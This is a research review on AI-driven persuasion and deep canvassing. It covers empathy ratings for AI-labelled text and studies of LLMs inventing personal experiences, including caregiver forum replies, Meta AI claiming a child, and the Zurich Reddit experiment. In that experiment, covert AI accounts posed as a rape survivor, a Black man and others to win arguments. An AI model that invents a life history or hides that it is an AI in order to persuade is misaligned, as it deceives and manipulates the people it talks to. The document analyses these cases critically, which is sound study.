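| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Loss when they believed an AI wrote it (*d*) |
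|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | 725 | Empathy of the reply | 0.34 |
| | | Shared warmth, energy and trust | 0.43 |
| Zhao | 272 | Empathy of the reply | 0.47 |
| | | Shared warmth, energy and trust | 0.37 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | 641 | Quality and three kinds of empathy | None detected |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | 500 | Quality of the advice | 0.26 |
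| | | Sharing the other person's feelings | 0.21 |
| | | Understanding those feelings, or wanting to help | None detected |

Festor and colleagues' participants judged advice to a stranger, so they had less reason to care whether anyone had understood them. The researchers had also picked the advice that sounded most human, which may have made the stated author matter less. Many participants in the first experiment hadn't taken in the label, and the researchers excluded 288 of the original 931 for failing to recall their instructions. In the second experiment, they repeated the label on every page and added an icon, and this time the label had some effect. People chatting with an AI that identifies itself would probably find it harder to overlook that they are talking to a machine.

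Listeners' reactions also depend on the kind of empathy. In one of their later studies, Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that showed understanding, shared the person's feelings or expressed care. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people rated understanding almost equally whether they thought a human or an AI had written the reply, but rated shared feeling and care lower when they thought it came from an AI. Zhao found the same pattern. This helps an honest AI, which can show that it has followed a voter's account without saying that it has felt the same way.

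People do not entirely reject the idea that an AI shares their feelings, though. Festor and colleagues asked whether the author seemed "to experience similar emotions or situations". With the AI label, the average answer was 3.08 out of 5, close to the midpoint, compared with 3.41 for the human label. People who are told that they are reading an AI's words may therefore still attribute a human past to it.

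Better wording can make up for the lower ratings that an AI label causes. In Festor and colleagues' second experiment, readers rated GPT-4's advice higher than human advice by *d* = 0.53 whatever the label, about twice the drop caused by the AI label. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, also reports that people rate an AI's language as more empathic than human language, but rate a text as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it. Shen and colleagues' tailored stories drew about as much empathy as human stories even when people knew an AI had written them, but GPT-3.5 had invented those stories to fit the participant. An honest AI could write a more attentive reply, but it could not alter a true story to fit the listener.

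### Whether people open up to a machine

An AI can reply to a personal story only if someone tells it one, and many people will. All 985 participants in Shen and colleagues' study wrote about their own lives on a website, sometimes about loneliness, trauma or loss. The researchers paid them, so this doesn't show that voters would do the same for a campaign's chatbot.

Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) compared people who believed they were talking to a chatbot with people who believed they were talking to a person. Talking about feelings helped both groups equally. Liang, Shi and colleagues (2021) note in *Dialoging Resonance* that it also had stronger effects than talking about facts, particularly on how warm people found their partner. The experiment suggests that people benefit as much from confiding in a machine as in a person, but a voter would still have to want to confide in one.

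When Rubin and colleagues offered people an immediate reply from an AI or a later one from a human, many chose to wait for the human. Some were willing to wait even if the human would only read what they had written and not reply. An AI can't offer a human reader, so an AI canvass that depends on voters' own stories could lose these people at the start. An experiment that assigns everyone to a chatbot would not detect this loss.

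A chatbot may get people to say more by talking about itself. Lee and colleagues (2020), whose work Liang and colleagues summarise, found that people revealed deeper thoughts and more feelings on sensitive subjects to a chatbot that disclosed a lot about itself than to one that disclosed little. Human canvassers rely on the same reciprocity when they share their own stories first.

Liang and colleagues tested which kind of disclosure works by having 372 people chat with a bot about films and their experiences of COVID-19. One version of the bot stuck to facts, another added opinions, a third also expressed emotions, and a fourth matched the depth of whatever the user disclosed. At the end of each chat, the bot recommended something, such as a film or a way to relieve anxiety. People who talked to the emotional version disclosed more deeply, enjoyed the chat more, found the bot warmer and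 were more inclined to accept its recommendations.

The bot had no emotions to disclose. Liang and colleagues give the example of someone who avoids horror films because they are "too scared to watch them", which would be false if a bot said it about itself. People responded even though they knew they were talking to a chatbot, so knowing this does not cancel the effect of an invented disclosure. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested whether a true disclosure would have worked as well.

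The closest thing to such a test is a much older experiment, which Youngme Moon published in 2000. A computer introduced personal questions with remarks about itself as a machine, for instance that it sometimes crashed for no obvious reason. People gave more intimate answers than when it asked the questions without those remarks. So people still reciprocate to some extent when a machine does not pretend to have a human life. It is unknown how this compares with their response to an invented human story, and Moon's computer could not hold a conversation or follow up on an answer as an LLM can.

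### Which half loses more

Telling a story probably loses more than asking for one when listeners know the speaker is a machine, though the evidence is indirect. The measured losses for stories and for empathic replies are about the same size, but an honest AI can reduce the loss for replies by asking questions and showing understanding, which lose little, and leaving out claims to share the voter's feelings. If it tells a story of its own, people know that the events never happened to it, and better writing does not change that. The ratings of human stories in Shen and colleagues' studies suggest that relaying a true story may avoid much of the loss. Since the canvassing experiments give better support for hearing a story than for being asked for one, an AI that can't relay true stories would lose the more valuable half of the exchange.

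It is harder to work out what these losses would do to prejudice. A drop in absorption matters to a campaign only if absorption changes attitudes:

loss of attitude change = loss of absorption × attitude change produced by each unit of absorption

If each standard deviation of absorption shifts attitudes by 0.1, Messingschlager and Appel's loss of 0.45 standard deviations would reduce an AI's effect on attitudes by 0.045 because listeners don't see it as human. That is more than half of the 0.08 that human canvassers achieved with the full immigration conversation. If absorption accompanies attitude change without causing it, lower absorption would not reduce the effect. The figure of 0.1 is only an assumption, and it would be difficult to measure because of the problem Blackwell and colleagues raise with tests of mechanisms.

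Few of these researchers measured prejudice, and few checked whether any change lasted. They mostly asked participants about absorption, empathy, enjoyment or warmth minutes afterwards. In the chatbot trials by Offer-Westort and colleagues and by Bashardoust and colleagues, some attitudes appeared to improve even though participants knew they were talking to a machine, so knowing this may not prevent persuasion. But neither team told a comparison group that the same words came from a person, so they couldn't measure how much this knowledge reduced the effect.

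## Records of AI systems inventing personal experience

An AI can still claim a past after people have been told that they are talking to a machine. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues, the researchers wrote such claims or prompted the models to make them. But LLMs also invent experiences without being asked to, most often in conversations much like the narrative exchange in a deep canvass.

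### When a user shares an experience

A 2026 experiment measured how often a reasoning model, an LLM that writes out intermediate steps before it replies, invented personal experiences. The rate was close to zero in the first test conversations, which drew users into relying on the model and gave it little occasion to talk about itself. In the next set, the user described something they had lived through and asked the model to respond in kind. The model then invented experiences on about 40 percent of its turns, including pets, a recent breakup, and a working-class childhood with a particular mother.

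The model invented a past on 22 percent of turns even with a plain assistant prompt, so a role set up by the prompt may be one cause but can't be the only one.

A single instruction not to claim a past cut the rate from 39 percent to 1 percent. An unrelated rule, added as a placebo, had no such effect, so the drop came from the instruction's content rather than from simply adding a rule.

These rates are per turn, and a conversation can contain several invitations to share. If the chance of an invention is *p* at each of *n* invitations, and each is independent of the others, then

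chance of at least one invented experience = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The full immigration script has two exchanges of stories. If a model invented personal experience in 22 percent of exchanges, it would do so in 39 percent of conversations. If the rate were 1 percent, it would do so in 2 percent of conversations, or about 200 in a campaign of 10,000. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because inventions are likely to cluster in the same conversations. A model that has mentioned a mother in the first exchange may well mention her again in the second.

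The 40 percent rate comes from one reasoning model, in conversations that asked for a personal story about as directly as possible, so it can't be taken as the rate for AI systems in general. The experiment also had no live users, and its dialogues were either generated under controlled prompts or taken from a public collection. The near-zero result in the first set shows that the rate depends heavily on the subject and direction of the conversation. For canvassing, the most important finding is that an invitation to reciprocate can lead a model to invent a past even under an ordinary prompt.

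The experiment also tested whether the invented past made users more dependent on the AI, but it had only 19 pairs of dialogues for this comparison. The result was inconclusive: the Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, was about 1.1, and a value of 1 favours neither. The experiment did not test whether the inventions persuaded anyone.

### Why an exchange of stories sets it off

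*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that a model may claim to have a life because the word "I" in its output does not refer to the model and instead "gets filled in by whatever the context makes likely." In the paper's tests, an LLM asked 25 times whether it was conscious said no 23 times, in the standard phrases of an AI assistant. An instruction about the format of the answer, which gave no hint about consciousness, reversed a third of the answers. When the model wrote a diary, the diary read like a person's because the model had learned from people's diaries.

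This argument can be applied to canvassing, since an LLM learns from text in which people answer one another. When someone describes their father's illness and asks whether the other person has been through anything similar, people usually reply with a story about their own family. A model that gives the most likely reply will tell such a story too, even though it has no family. A question about a tax rate doesn't prompt a personal story in the same way, because people usually answer it with reasons.

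Narrative exchange depends on people answering one personal story with another. The script for human canvassers has them share a hardship of their own, so an LLM that follows it unchanged has to invent one. If a designer removes that step, a voter may still ask the LLM about its own experience.

This explanation fits the effect of the instruction not to claim a past, since that instruction changes the context and therefore the likely reply. It is still an inference, because the tests in *Who Put the I in AI?* concerned consciousness and diaries, not stories told to build rapport. Models also differ in how readily they invent personal experience, as their replies to people caring for relatives with dementia show.

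### Replies to dementia caregivers

In *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied two online forums for caregivers, Reddit's r/Alzheimers and the Alzheimer's Association's ALZConnected. They collected about 11,000 posts and 92,000 comments, then had three LLMs answer every post in the style of a fellow caregiver. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and MedGemma, a small medical model from Google.

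The researchers read 1,000 of the human replies closely and sorted the personal stories in them by purpose. The most common kind, in about a quarter of replies, described dealing with doctors, care homes, insurance or legal arrangements. Others described grief, gave advice based on what the writer had tried, or told the caregiver that someone else had been through the same thing. Some were warnings, including a paraphrased example in which a family thought turning off the stove would be enough, until the writer's mother found another way to use it.

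They then read 637 of the AI replies, between 196 and 224 from each model, to see what had become of these stories:

- Llama sometimes claimed to have lived through them, with phrases such as "I've been in similar situations" and "I've been there too."
- GPT-4o-mini generally turned them into statements about caregivers as a group, such as "Many caregivers share these feelings."
- MedGemma mostly reflected the caregiver's feelings back, for example by saying that the person sounded worried and unsure what to do next.

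In one reply, Llama wrote that it had been there too and then suggested making mealtimes more engaging. The claim makes an ordinary tip look like something the writer has tried at home with a relative who had stopped eating. Human caregivers give advice this way, and readers have reason to trust it more than a tip from a leaflet, but that extra trust has no basis when the experience is invented.

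Some replies made a less obvious claim, such as "Many caregivers have shared with me," which suggests that people have confided in the speaker. Hackenburg and colleagues led models to make the same kind of claim with a storytelling prompt that told them to describe someone they had recently spoken to online. A filter that checks only for invented relatives or illnesses would miss these claims.

The researchers also counted words across all the replies. The table gives the number of words of each type per 100 words of text.

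| Type of word | Human caregivers | Llama | GPT-4o-mini | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| "We", "us", "our" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Words about the past | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| "You", "your" | 3.4 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.9 |

With the three models combined, human and AI replies differed greatly in their use of "I" and similar words (*d* = 1.04) and of words about the past (*d* = 0.75). Even when told to sound like a peer, the models talked mostly about the caregiver and seldom about themselves.

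Counting first-person words is a poor way to measure invented experience. "I've been there too" contains only one, so a 100-word reply that included it and no other first-person words would score well below the human average. "I'm sorry to hear that" also contains one but claims no personal experience. Llama's higher count is consistent with its more frequent claims of experience, but it doesn't show how many replies contained such a claim, and Goel and colleagues don't report a rate.

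Their prompt also encouraged the behaviour by asking the models to respond as peers. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini are small models from 2024, so their replies are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 would do. All three models received the same posts and were given the same role, yet GPT-4o-mini generally avoided claiming personal experience. An LLM can therefore sound like a warm peer without inventing a life. Goel and colleagues did not ask caregivers what they thought of the replies, so it is unclear whether avoiding such claims made the replies less comforting.

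### Invented lives on r/ChangeMyView

The best-documented case of AI systems using invented lives to persuade people is an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its writer a "delta".

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written comments through accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. According to their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), LLMs wrote 16 possible replies to each new post the researchers selected. Another LLM compared the replies in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the researchers posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that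 had earned deltas.

Many of the comments included a life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and gave his age at the time, the woman's age, and how others had reacted. Another account wrote "as a Black man" while criticising Black Lives Matter, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The forum moderators' announcement, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), also lists accounts that claimed to be a trauma counsellor and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes an account that claimed to have been a surrogate mother and used this to argue against a ban on paid surrogacy.

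In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a comment that is especially close to deep canvassing. The account claimed to have a Hispanic wife whose parents had come from El Salvador, and used her family's strict views on immigration to make its argument. From a human canvasser with a real spouse, this would be a relayed story, but Willison points out that these relatives did not exist. The details were also inconsistent, since the account wrote that the wife's mother had immigrated from El Salvador and, a few lines later, that the mother had been born just inside the US border.

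Willison also quotes a prompt from the researchers' plans that prohibited deception and lying about facts and real events, but allowed the model to "make up a persona" and describe that persona's past as its own. Whoever wrote the prompt evidently did not count a false biography as deception. A general rule to be truthful may therefore not prevent invented experiences unless it explicitly forbids them.

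Human review did not catch the invented experiences either. The researchers read every comment and told the moderators they had done so to make sure none was harmful, but they were looking for other problems. One rule in their plan, quoted by the social scientist Kevin Munger, favoured concealment: the team would delete any comment that explicitly mentioned being AI-generated. The plan also had the team tell one of the models that users had given informed consent, which Munger notes in *do not worry about ethical implications* was false.

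### How common the invented identities were

Reddit later let the moderators release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts, using an LLM to label each one. In 657 comments (42.9 percent), the account claimed an identity in the first person. In 64.7 percent, it gave direct personal experience as a reason to be believed. Earlier studies of the same forum had found that most counter-arguments by human users claimed no authority of any kind.

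A comment counted as claiming an identity if it mentioned a nationality or a job, so the 42.9 percent includes comments that didn't tell a life story. Even a remark like "I work in tech", which might be true and unimportant from a human user, is always an invention from an AI, though a less serious one than a claim to have survived rape. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors.

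The way the researchers chose comments may also have raised the share. The models wrote 16 replies to each post, and the researchers posted only the one that another LLM ranked highest. If that LLM preferred vivid personal detail, the published comments would contain more of it than the models usually produced. The figure can't be compared directly with the 22 percent that the reasoning model reached under a plain prompt, because it comes from a system that was built to win arguments and had permission to invent.

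### Whether the invented lives persuaded anyone

The Zurich team reported high success rates. The table shows the share of comments that earned a delta in each randomly assigned group of posts, and the rate for human users.

| Group | What the models had to work with | Share that earned a delta | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post, plus the writer's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
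| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers varied what the models knew about the reader and how the models were trained, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of inventing a life. To isolate it, they would have needed to let the models make up a persona for some randomly chosen posts and forbid it for the rest.

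The Decoder suggests that the personas belonged to the personalised condition. If so, the closest available test of their effect is the difference between 18 and 17 percent, which gives no sign that they helped. With around 160 posts in each group, though, the margin of error on that difference is about eight percentage points either way. Nobody can check the suggestion against the released comments, because the archive does not identify which group each comment came from.

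The comparison with human users is also uneven, because most people on the forum presumably argue from their own lives, while the AI accounts could invent whichever life suited the argument. Willison therefore suggests that the results may show only that debaters who can make up stories, whether people or machines, do better than those who can't. Munger adds that few users would put as much effort into a reply as an LLM does. A fair test would have to let the human users invent stories too, or prevent the AI from doing so.

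Munger also objects that the researchers excluded every post that its writer or someone else later deleted, which cut the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If people were more likely to delete posts on which the AI had failed to persuade them, excluding those posts would inflate the success rate. Munger thinks this could explain the whole effect.

The published figures suggest that it could not. If the three groups were about the same size, roughly 70 of the 478 comments earned a delta. Suppose that none of the comments on the 583 deleted posts would have earned one:

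70 ÷ 1,061 ≈ 6.6 percent

That is less than half the average rate in the draft, but more than twice the human rate. The Decoder counted 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a similar rate of 7.7 percent. The AI comments probably did earn deltas more often than the average human comment, but by a much smaller factor than the draft reports.

Even a delta is weak evidence of a changed mind, because it shows only that someone found a reply convincing at the time. Nobody surveyed these people weeks later, as Broockman and Kalla did after their canvasses. Forum users also asked how the researchers could know that the accounts they were persuading were run by humans.

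Hackenburg and colleagues' randomised comparison, in which storytelling gave models no advantage, is better evidence of how persuasive an invented story is. However, its participants knew they might be talking to an AI, while users of r/ChangeMyView had every reason to think that the survivor and the surrogate mother were real. According to the draft, nobody on the forum said they suspected that an AI had written the comments. An invented life could be more persuasive when readers have no reason to doubt it, but the Zurich results can't show whether it is.

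### What happened when people found out

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject's importance justified it. On April 26 the moderators told the community and published a list of accounts. They said they would have refused permission if asked.

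Much of the anger was about the invented lives. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a moderator as saying that the accounts had claimed to be a Black man and a sexual assault survivor "when those are manifestly untrue." Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum's users would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could do its work if they didn't.

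Gilbert's worry applies to canvassing too. A voter who learns that an AI made up a story about its sick mother may become suspicious of the next canvasser, whose mother really was ill. The invented story would then also harm people who had told the truth, though no one has measured by how much.

The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It judged the risks to users to be minimal, and at first the university defended publication. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said that the company was considering legal action. The university then said that the results would not be published. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports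 that the researchers apologised and that Reddit was increasing its efforts to verify that users are human.

### An AI parent in a Facebook group

Secrecy made the Zurich case worse, but an AI can also invent personal experience when people know it is an AI. In 2024 Meta's AI assistant joined a discussion in a Facebook group for New York parents. Willison recalls that it claimed to have "a child who is also 2e" ("twice exceptional", meaning both gifted and disabled) and who had attended the city's gifted and talented programme.

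Facebook labelled the post as coming from Meta AI, so a careful reader could work out that there was no child. As in the caregiver forums, parents in such a group answer one another from experience, and a helpful member would be likely to mention having a child in the programme. This single post doesn't show how often the assistant did the same thing elsewhere.

The label also solved only part of the problem. Parents could see that the speaker was a machine and discount its claim to have a child, but they still couldn't tell whether anything the assistant wrote about the programme came from a family that had been through it. A parent choosing a school for a disabled child needs to know that, and the invented child made it harder to find out.

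## When telling a story is honest

The parents in the Facebook group could see that Meta's assistant was a machine, but its claim to have a child was still false. An AI canvasser could likewise disclose that it is an AI and still tell voters about experiences it never had. Philosophers distinguish lying from misleading, and both from open fiction. These distinctions help show what an AI can honestly say when the script calls for a story.

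### Lying, misleading and open fiction

The philosopher James Mahon compares the main definitions of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). According to the traditional one, a person lies if they

1. make a statement
2. that they believe is false
3. to another person
4. with the intention that this person believe it.

A statement that the speaker believes can't be a lie on this definition, but it can still deceive. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call this a palter, a truthful statement meant to make someone believe something false.

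Novelists and actors say false things without lying, because they don't intend anyone to believe them. But a novelist who wants readers to believe that an invented plot is a true story in disguise is telling what Mahon calls a "fiction lie".

Some philosophers think that a person can lie without intending to deceive anyone. Thomas Carson thinks lying depends instead on whether the speaker guarantees the truth of a statement, openly or by implication. In Jennifer Saul's version, people lie when they say something they believe is false and think they are in a situation that carries such a guarantee, unless they have misspoken or are using metaphor, exaggeration or irony. Unlike a bedtime story, a story told on a doorstep normally carries this guarantee, because the canvasser presents it as something that happened.

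All these definitions refer to what the speaker believes, and it is disputed whether an LLM believes or intends anything. That doesn't matter much when a campaign writes a made-up childhood into a chatbot's instructions, because the campaign has the necessary beliefs and intentions. People can lie to other people through a machine, for example by typing false answers into a cash machine. If the model produces the childhood unprompted, there may be no liar, but the voter ends up with the same false belief. Many philosophers would say the voter was misled rather than deceived, because they reserve "deceive" for intentional acts.

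In another of Mahon's examples, a man with no children begs for money by saying, "All my children need medical attention." Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued that he is not lying if he thinks the sentence is neither true nor false because he has no children. An AI that talks about its mother could make the same excuse. But the beggar is still trying to deceive people, and those who give him money have been fooled. It is more useful for an AI canvasser to ask what an ordinary listener will believe after hearing a sentence, and whether that belief is true, than to ask whether the sentence counts as a lie.

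### Who speaks and who lived it

In his essay "Footing" (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three roles that we usually combine when we call someone "the speaker". The animator voices the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the person whose position they express. When a press secretary reads out a president's statement, the secretary is the animator, a speechwriter may be the author, and the president is the principal.

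Melanie Mitchell filled all three roles when she told voters about her abortion. She had also lived through it herself, which is separate from those roles. If a trainer had rewritten her story, she would no longer have been its only author, but the story would still have been first-hand.

An AI can honestly relay Mitchell's account of being pregnant at 19, whether it quotes or paraphrases her, as long as it makes clear that the story is hers. "Melanie told voters that her doctors said it was her or the baby" does this. "My doctors said it was me or the baby" would be dishonest because it presents the AI as the person who lived the story.

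An LLM that composes the words itself risks adding a detail to make the story flow better. When it paraphrases, it can change the wording but not the events, and anything it puts in quotation marks has to be Mitchell's exact words.

The role of principal matters when the conversation turns from the story to the policy. A canvasser argues for the campaign's position, which volunteers usually share. In Crabtree and colleagues' trial, the chatbot presented itself as one of the people who held the position when it wrote of "those of us who believe in compassion and fairness". It could accurately have written "the campaign that runs this chat believes".

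### Seven sentences

Suppose a campaign uses an AI to talk with voters about undocumented immigrants. The voter knows it is an AI, and the conversation has reached the point where a human canvasser would offer a story. The table shows seven things the AI might say. In the relayed account, Rosa is a real person who told the campaign her story and agreed to its use.

| Kind of sentence | Example | What the voter will probably believe | Is it true? |
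|---|---|---|---|
| Invented experience | "My mother cleaned offices at night, and I lay awake until she got home." | The speaker, or someone behind it, had this childhood | No |
| Shared "we" | "We all know what it is like to need help and be afraid to ask." | The speaker has felt this too | Not of the speaker |
| Relayed account | "Rosa, who cleans offices here, told our campaign that she was afraid to call an ambulance for her son." | Rosa exists and said this about her own life | Yes |
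| Composite told as one person | "Ana lost her job, then her home, and then her son fell ill." | One woman went through all of this | No, if three women did |
| Openly imagined case | "Imagine a cleaner who is afraid to call an ambulance for her son." | Such things happen, perhaps often | Only if they do |
| "People have told me" | "Many people have told me they are afraid to call an ambulance." | The speaker has talked with these people and remembers it | Usually not |
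| The AI's own situation | "I'm an AI, so I have never been ill or needed a doctor." | The speaker is a machine with no such history | Yes |

When an AI says "We all know what it is like", voters may think it is claiming experience of its own, because it says this at the moment when a canvasser would mention a personal hardship. Festor and colleagues' readers gave middling answers, not low ones, when asked if an AI author seemed to have had similar emotions or experiences. Some voters may hear the phrase only as "this is common", which would make it similar to the polite untruths Mahon discusses. A servant's "Madam is not at home", for example, is not a lie if the visitor understands it to mean that she doesn't want company. "Most people know what it is like" makes the same point without including the speaker.

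Whether the relayed account is honest depends on facts the voter can't see. An LLM can invent a Rosa as easily as it can describe a real one, and the two accounts would look alike. Mahon quotes Seana Shiffrin's view that people lie if they assert something without qualification when they have no idea whether it is true. An AI therefore needs a record of whose story it is, how the campaign collected it and what Rosa agreed to.

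Every part of the composite may be true, but the combination can describe a life that nobody has had. Suppose that each of Ana's three misfortunes happens to one cleaner in ten in a given year. If they were independent, all three would happen to the same person in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one case in 1,000. Real misfortunes tend to come together, so the true figure would be higher, but the composite would still make Ana's life sound more ordinary than it is. The AI could avoid this by saying, "I have put this together from what three women told us."

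An AI that says "imagine" isn't claiming that the cleaner exists, but listeners will still assume that it chose a realistic case. An opposing campaign could ask the same voter to imagine an immigrant who commits a murder. Neither campaign would have said anything false, but each could leave the voter with a wrong idea of what is typical.

An LLM does not normally remember other people's conversations, so it usually can't honestly say "people have told me", which resembles a line from the caregiver study. If it did, the sentence could be true, but the voter would have good reason to wonder what the AI would tell the next person about this conversation. The AI can avoid both problems by naming a survey or a published collection of accounts.

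Researchers disagree about how an AI should describe its own situation. In *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems*, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023) object even to some true statements. In one example, a chatbot is asked whether it loves the feeling of sun on its skin and replies, "I don't have a physical form". They would rewrite this as a statement about language models in general, because "I" invites people to treat the system as a person. In *From Pixels to Personas*, Li, Hazarika and colleagues (2024) sort language that invites this into four kinds: claims to have a body, attempts to build a relationship, expressions of feeling or opinion, and claims to an identity such as a life history. Their examples of identity claims include "I was created in a lab in 2019", which could be true of some systems.

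Sounding human is a different fault from saying something false, so an AI can honestly say "I" as long as the rest of the sentence is true. Small phrases still need care. An AI that says "I'd love to hear about yours" is claiming to have a wish, which it can avoid by asking, "Would you be willing to tell me about a time like that?"

### Whether disclosure cancels the falsehood

Someone could defend the invented mother by arguing that nobody is fooled. Carson describes two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits. When one of them says "That is the highest I can go", both know it may well be untrue, so the speaker isn't guaranteeing that it's true and, in Carson's view, isn't lying. If every voter knows that an AI has no mother, a story about her might be as harmless as the negotiator's bluff.

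But for this defence to work, the voter must know more than that the speaker is a machine. In *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, Gros, Li and Yu (2021) collected more than 2,500 ways of asking "are you a robot?" and a similar number of questions and remarks to which "I am a machine" would be a poor or incomplete reply. They put "are you a mother?" in the second group, because confirming that the system isn't human would not answer it. A voter who accepts that the speaker is an AI may still suppose that the mother in its story is the mother of a programmer, a campaign worker or someone whose story the AI has learned. Gros, Li and Yu also cite a survey of 2,000 Americans that found misunderstandings about AI, and warn designers not to assume that users know how these systems work.

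If every voter does understand, the story may have no effect, and then the campaign loses nothing by dropping it. But the story may still affect them, as Liang and colleagues' chatbot affected people when it expressed emotions, even though they knew it was a chatbot. Abercrombie and colleagues cite research in which people answered a machine's personal disclosures with their own even when the machine's were "patently disingenuous". They also report that people mostly treat machines as human automatically, without believing that they are.

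In that case nobody has been deceived, but the campaign is relying on a reflex. Gros and colleagues call this "dishonest anthropomorphism", in which designers give a machine false human signals to exploit people's ingrained reactions. One example is a robot that appears to cover its eyes while it keeps watching through a camera in its neck, which is dishonest even when people know it is a robot.

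A defender could reply that novels move readers who know the characters never lived. This is a reasonable argument for openly imagined cases. An AI can ask the voter to picture a cleaner and include everything that is moving about her life. Calling her "my mother" would add only a false claim that she and the AI are related.

### Rehearsed and selected stories

Human canvassers practise their stories and drop the parts that don't work. A voter may think the conversation has just reminded the canvasser of a story that the canvasser has already told many times. It might therefore seem unfair to hold an AI to a higher standard.

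Practice changes how a canvasser tells a story but doesn't make the story false. A voter who learned that Mitchell had rehearsed might feel slightly less special, but would still have a reason to listen to her. The voter would lose that reason on learning that she had never been pregnant, because her story depends on the pregnancy being real.

Selection is a more serious problem, because a true story can mislead people about how often such things happen. The problem is bigger for an AI, which could search thousands of accounts for the one most likely to move a particular voter, whereas a human canvasser can draw only on one life and the lives of some friends and relatives. Suppose an event happens to one person in 1,000. A canvasser who knows 50 unconnected people has about a 5 percent chance of knowing someone it happened to, while an archive of 5,000 accounts has about a 99 percent chance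 of containing such a case. A case the canvasser happens to know of is therefore weak evidence that such events are not extremely rare. The same story from the archive is almost no evidence of that, but voters will probably draw the same conclusion from both.

Some voters learned from Mitchell that a case like hers counts as an abortion. One true case is enough to show that, but not to show how many abortions are like hers. When the argument depends on how common such cases are, an honest AI has to say how common they are, even if that weakens the story.

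Campaigners would object that all advocacy works by choosing striking cases. Voters know this, and they discount what a volunteer wearing a campaign badge tells them. They may not apply the same discount to an AI, particularly one they otherwise use for recipes and homework. The AI should therefore say early on which campaign it is working for, since disclosing that it is an AI doesn't tell voters this.

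### Asking for a disclosure and risking nothing

An AI that asks voters about a time when they needed help might hear about an addiction, a bankruptcy or the death of a child. A human canvasser who asks the same question usually offers something personal too. The AI has no secrets or reputation among the neighbours to risk, so the exchange can seem unfair even if everything the AI says is true.

Unequal disclosure isn't always wrong, however. Doctors, therapists and journalists ask for much more than they reveal. A journalist is a better comparison for the canvasser than the therapist Broockman suggested, because a therapist works for the patient and has a duty of confidentiality, while a canvasser works for a campaign that wants the voter to change. People can reasonably confide in a journalist who discloses nothing personal if the journalist explains who they work for and how they will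 use the answers.

The human exchange is also less equal than it looks. The canvasser has chosen and practised a story in advance and tells it to a stranger they may never meet again. The voter has had no time to prepare and is standing at their own front door. A rebuff can hurt the canvasser, but the exchange is probably acceptable because voters know roughly what they are taking part in, can refuse, and lose little by answering, rather than because both sides take equal risks.

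An AI canvass can fail on all three counts. Some voters will not realise that a campaign is behind the chat, and others may feel they have to answer to continue. A chat also leaves a complete written record, which the campaign could search later to decide how to approach the same person again. To treat voters fairly, the campaign would have to tell them, before asking the question, what it keeps and who can read it, and let them skip the question.

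An invented disclosure makes the exchange much less fair. The voter reveals something true in return for something false, and may reveal more because the AI seemed to confide first. A relayed story is fairer, since Rosa did take a risk when she told the campaign about her son. But the voter is not confiding in Rosa, and the AI should not suggest that they are.

### Agreeing to a persona

People sometimes want an AI to have a made-up life. Li and colleagues argue that a detailed identity can improve a virtual role-playing game, and that an engaging personality suits a virtual companion. They had GPT-4 rewrite chatbot replies with and without human-like claims, so that designers could choose between them. GPT-4 removed the claims in 98.3 percent of 300 test exchanges, according to an automated classifier that made a fair number of mistakes. Designers can usually remove a false life story from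 a reply, so keeping one is a choice.

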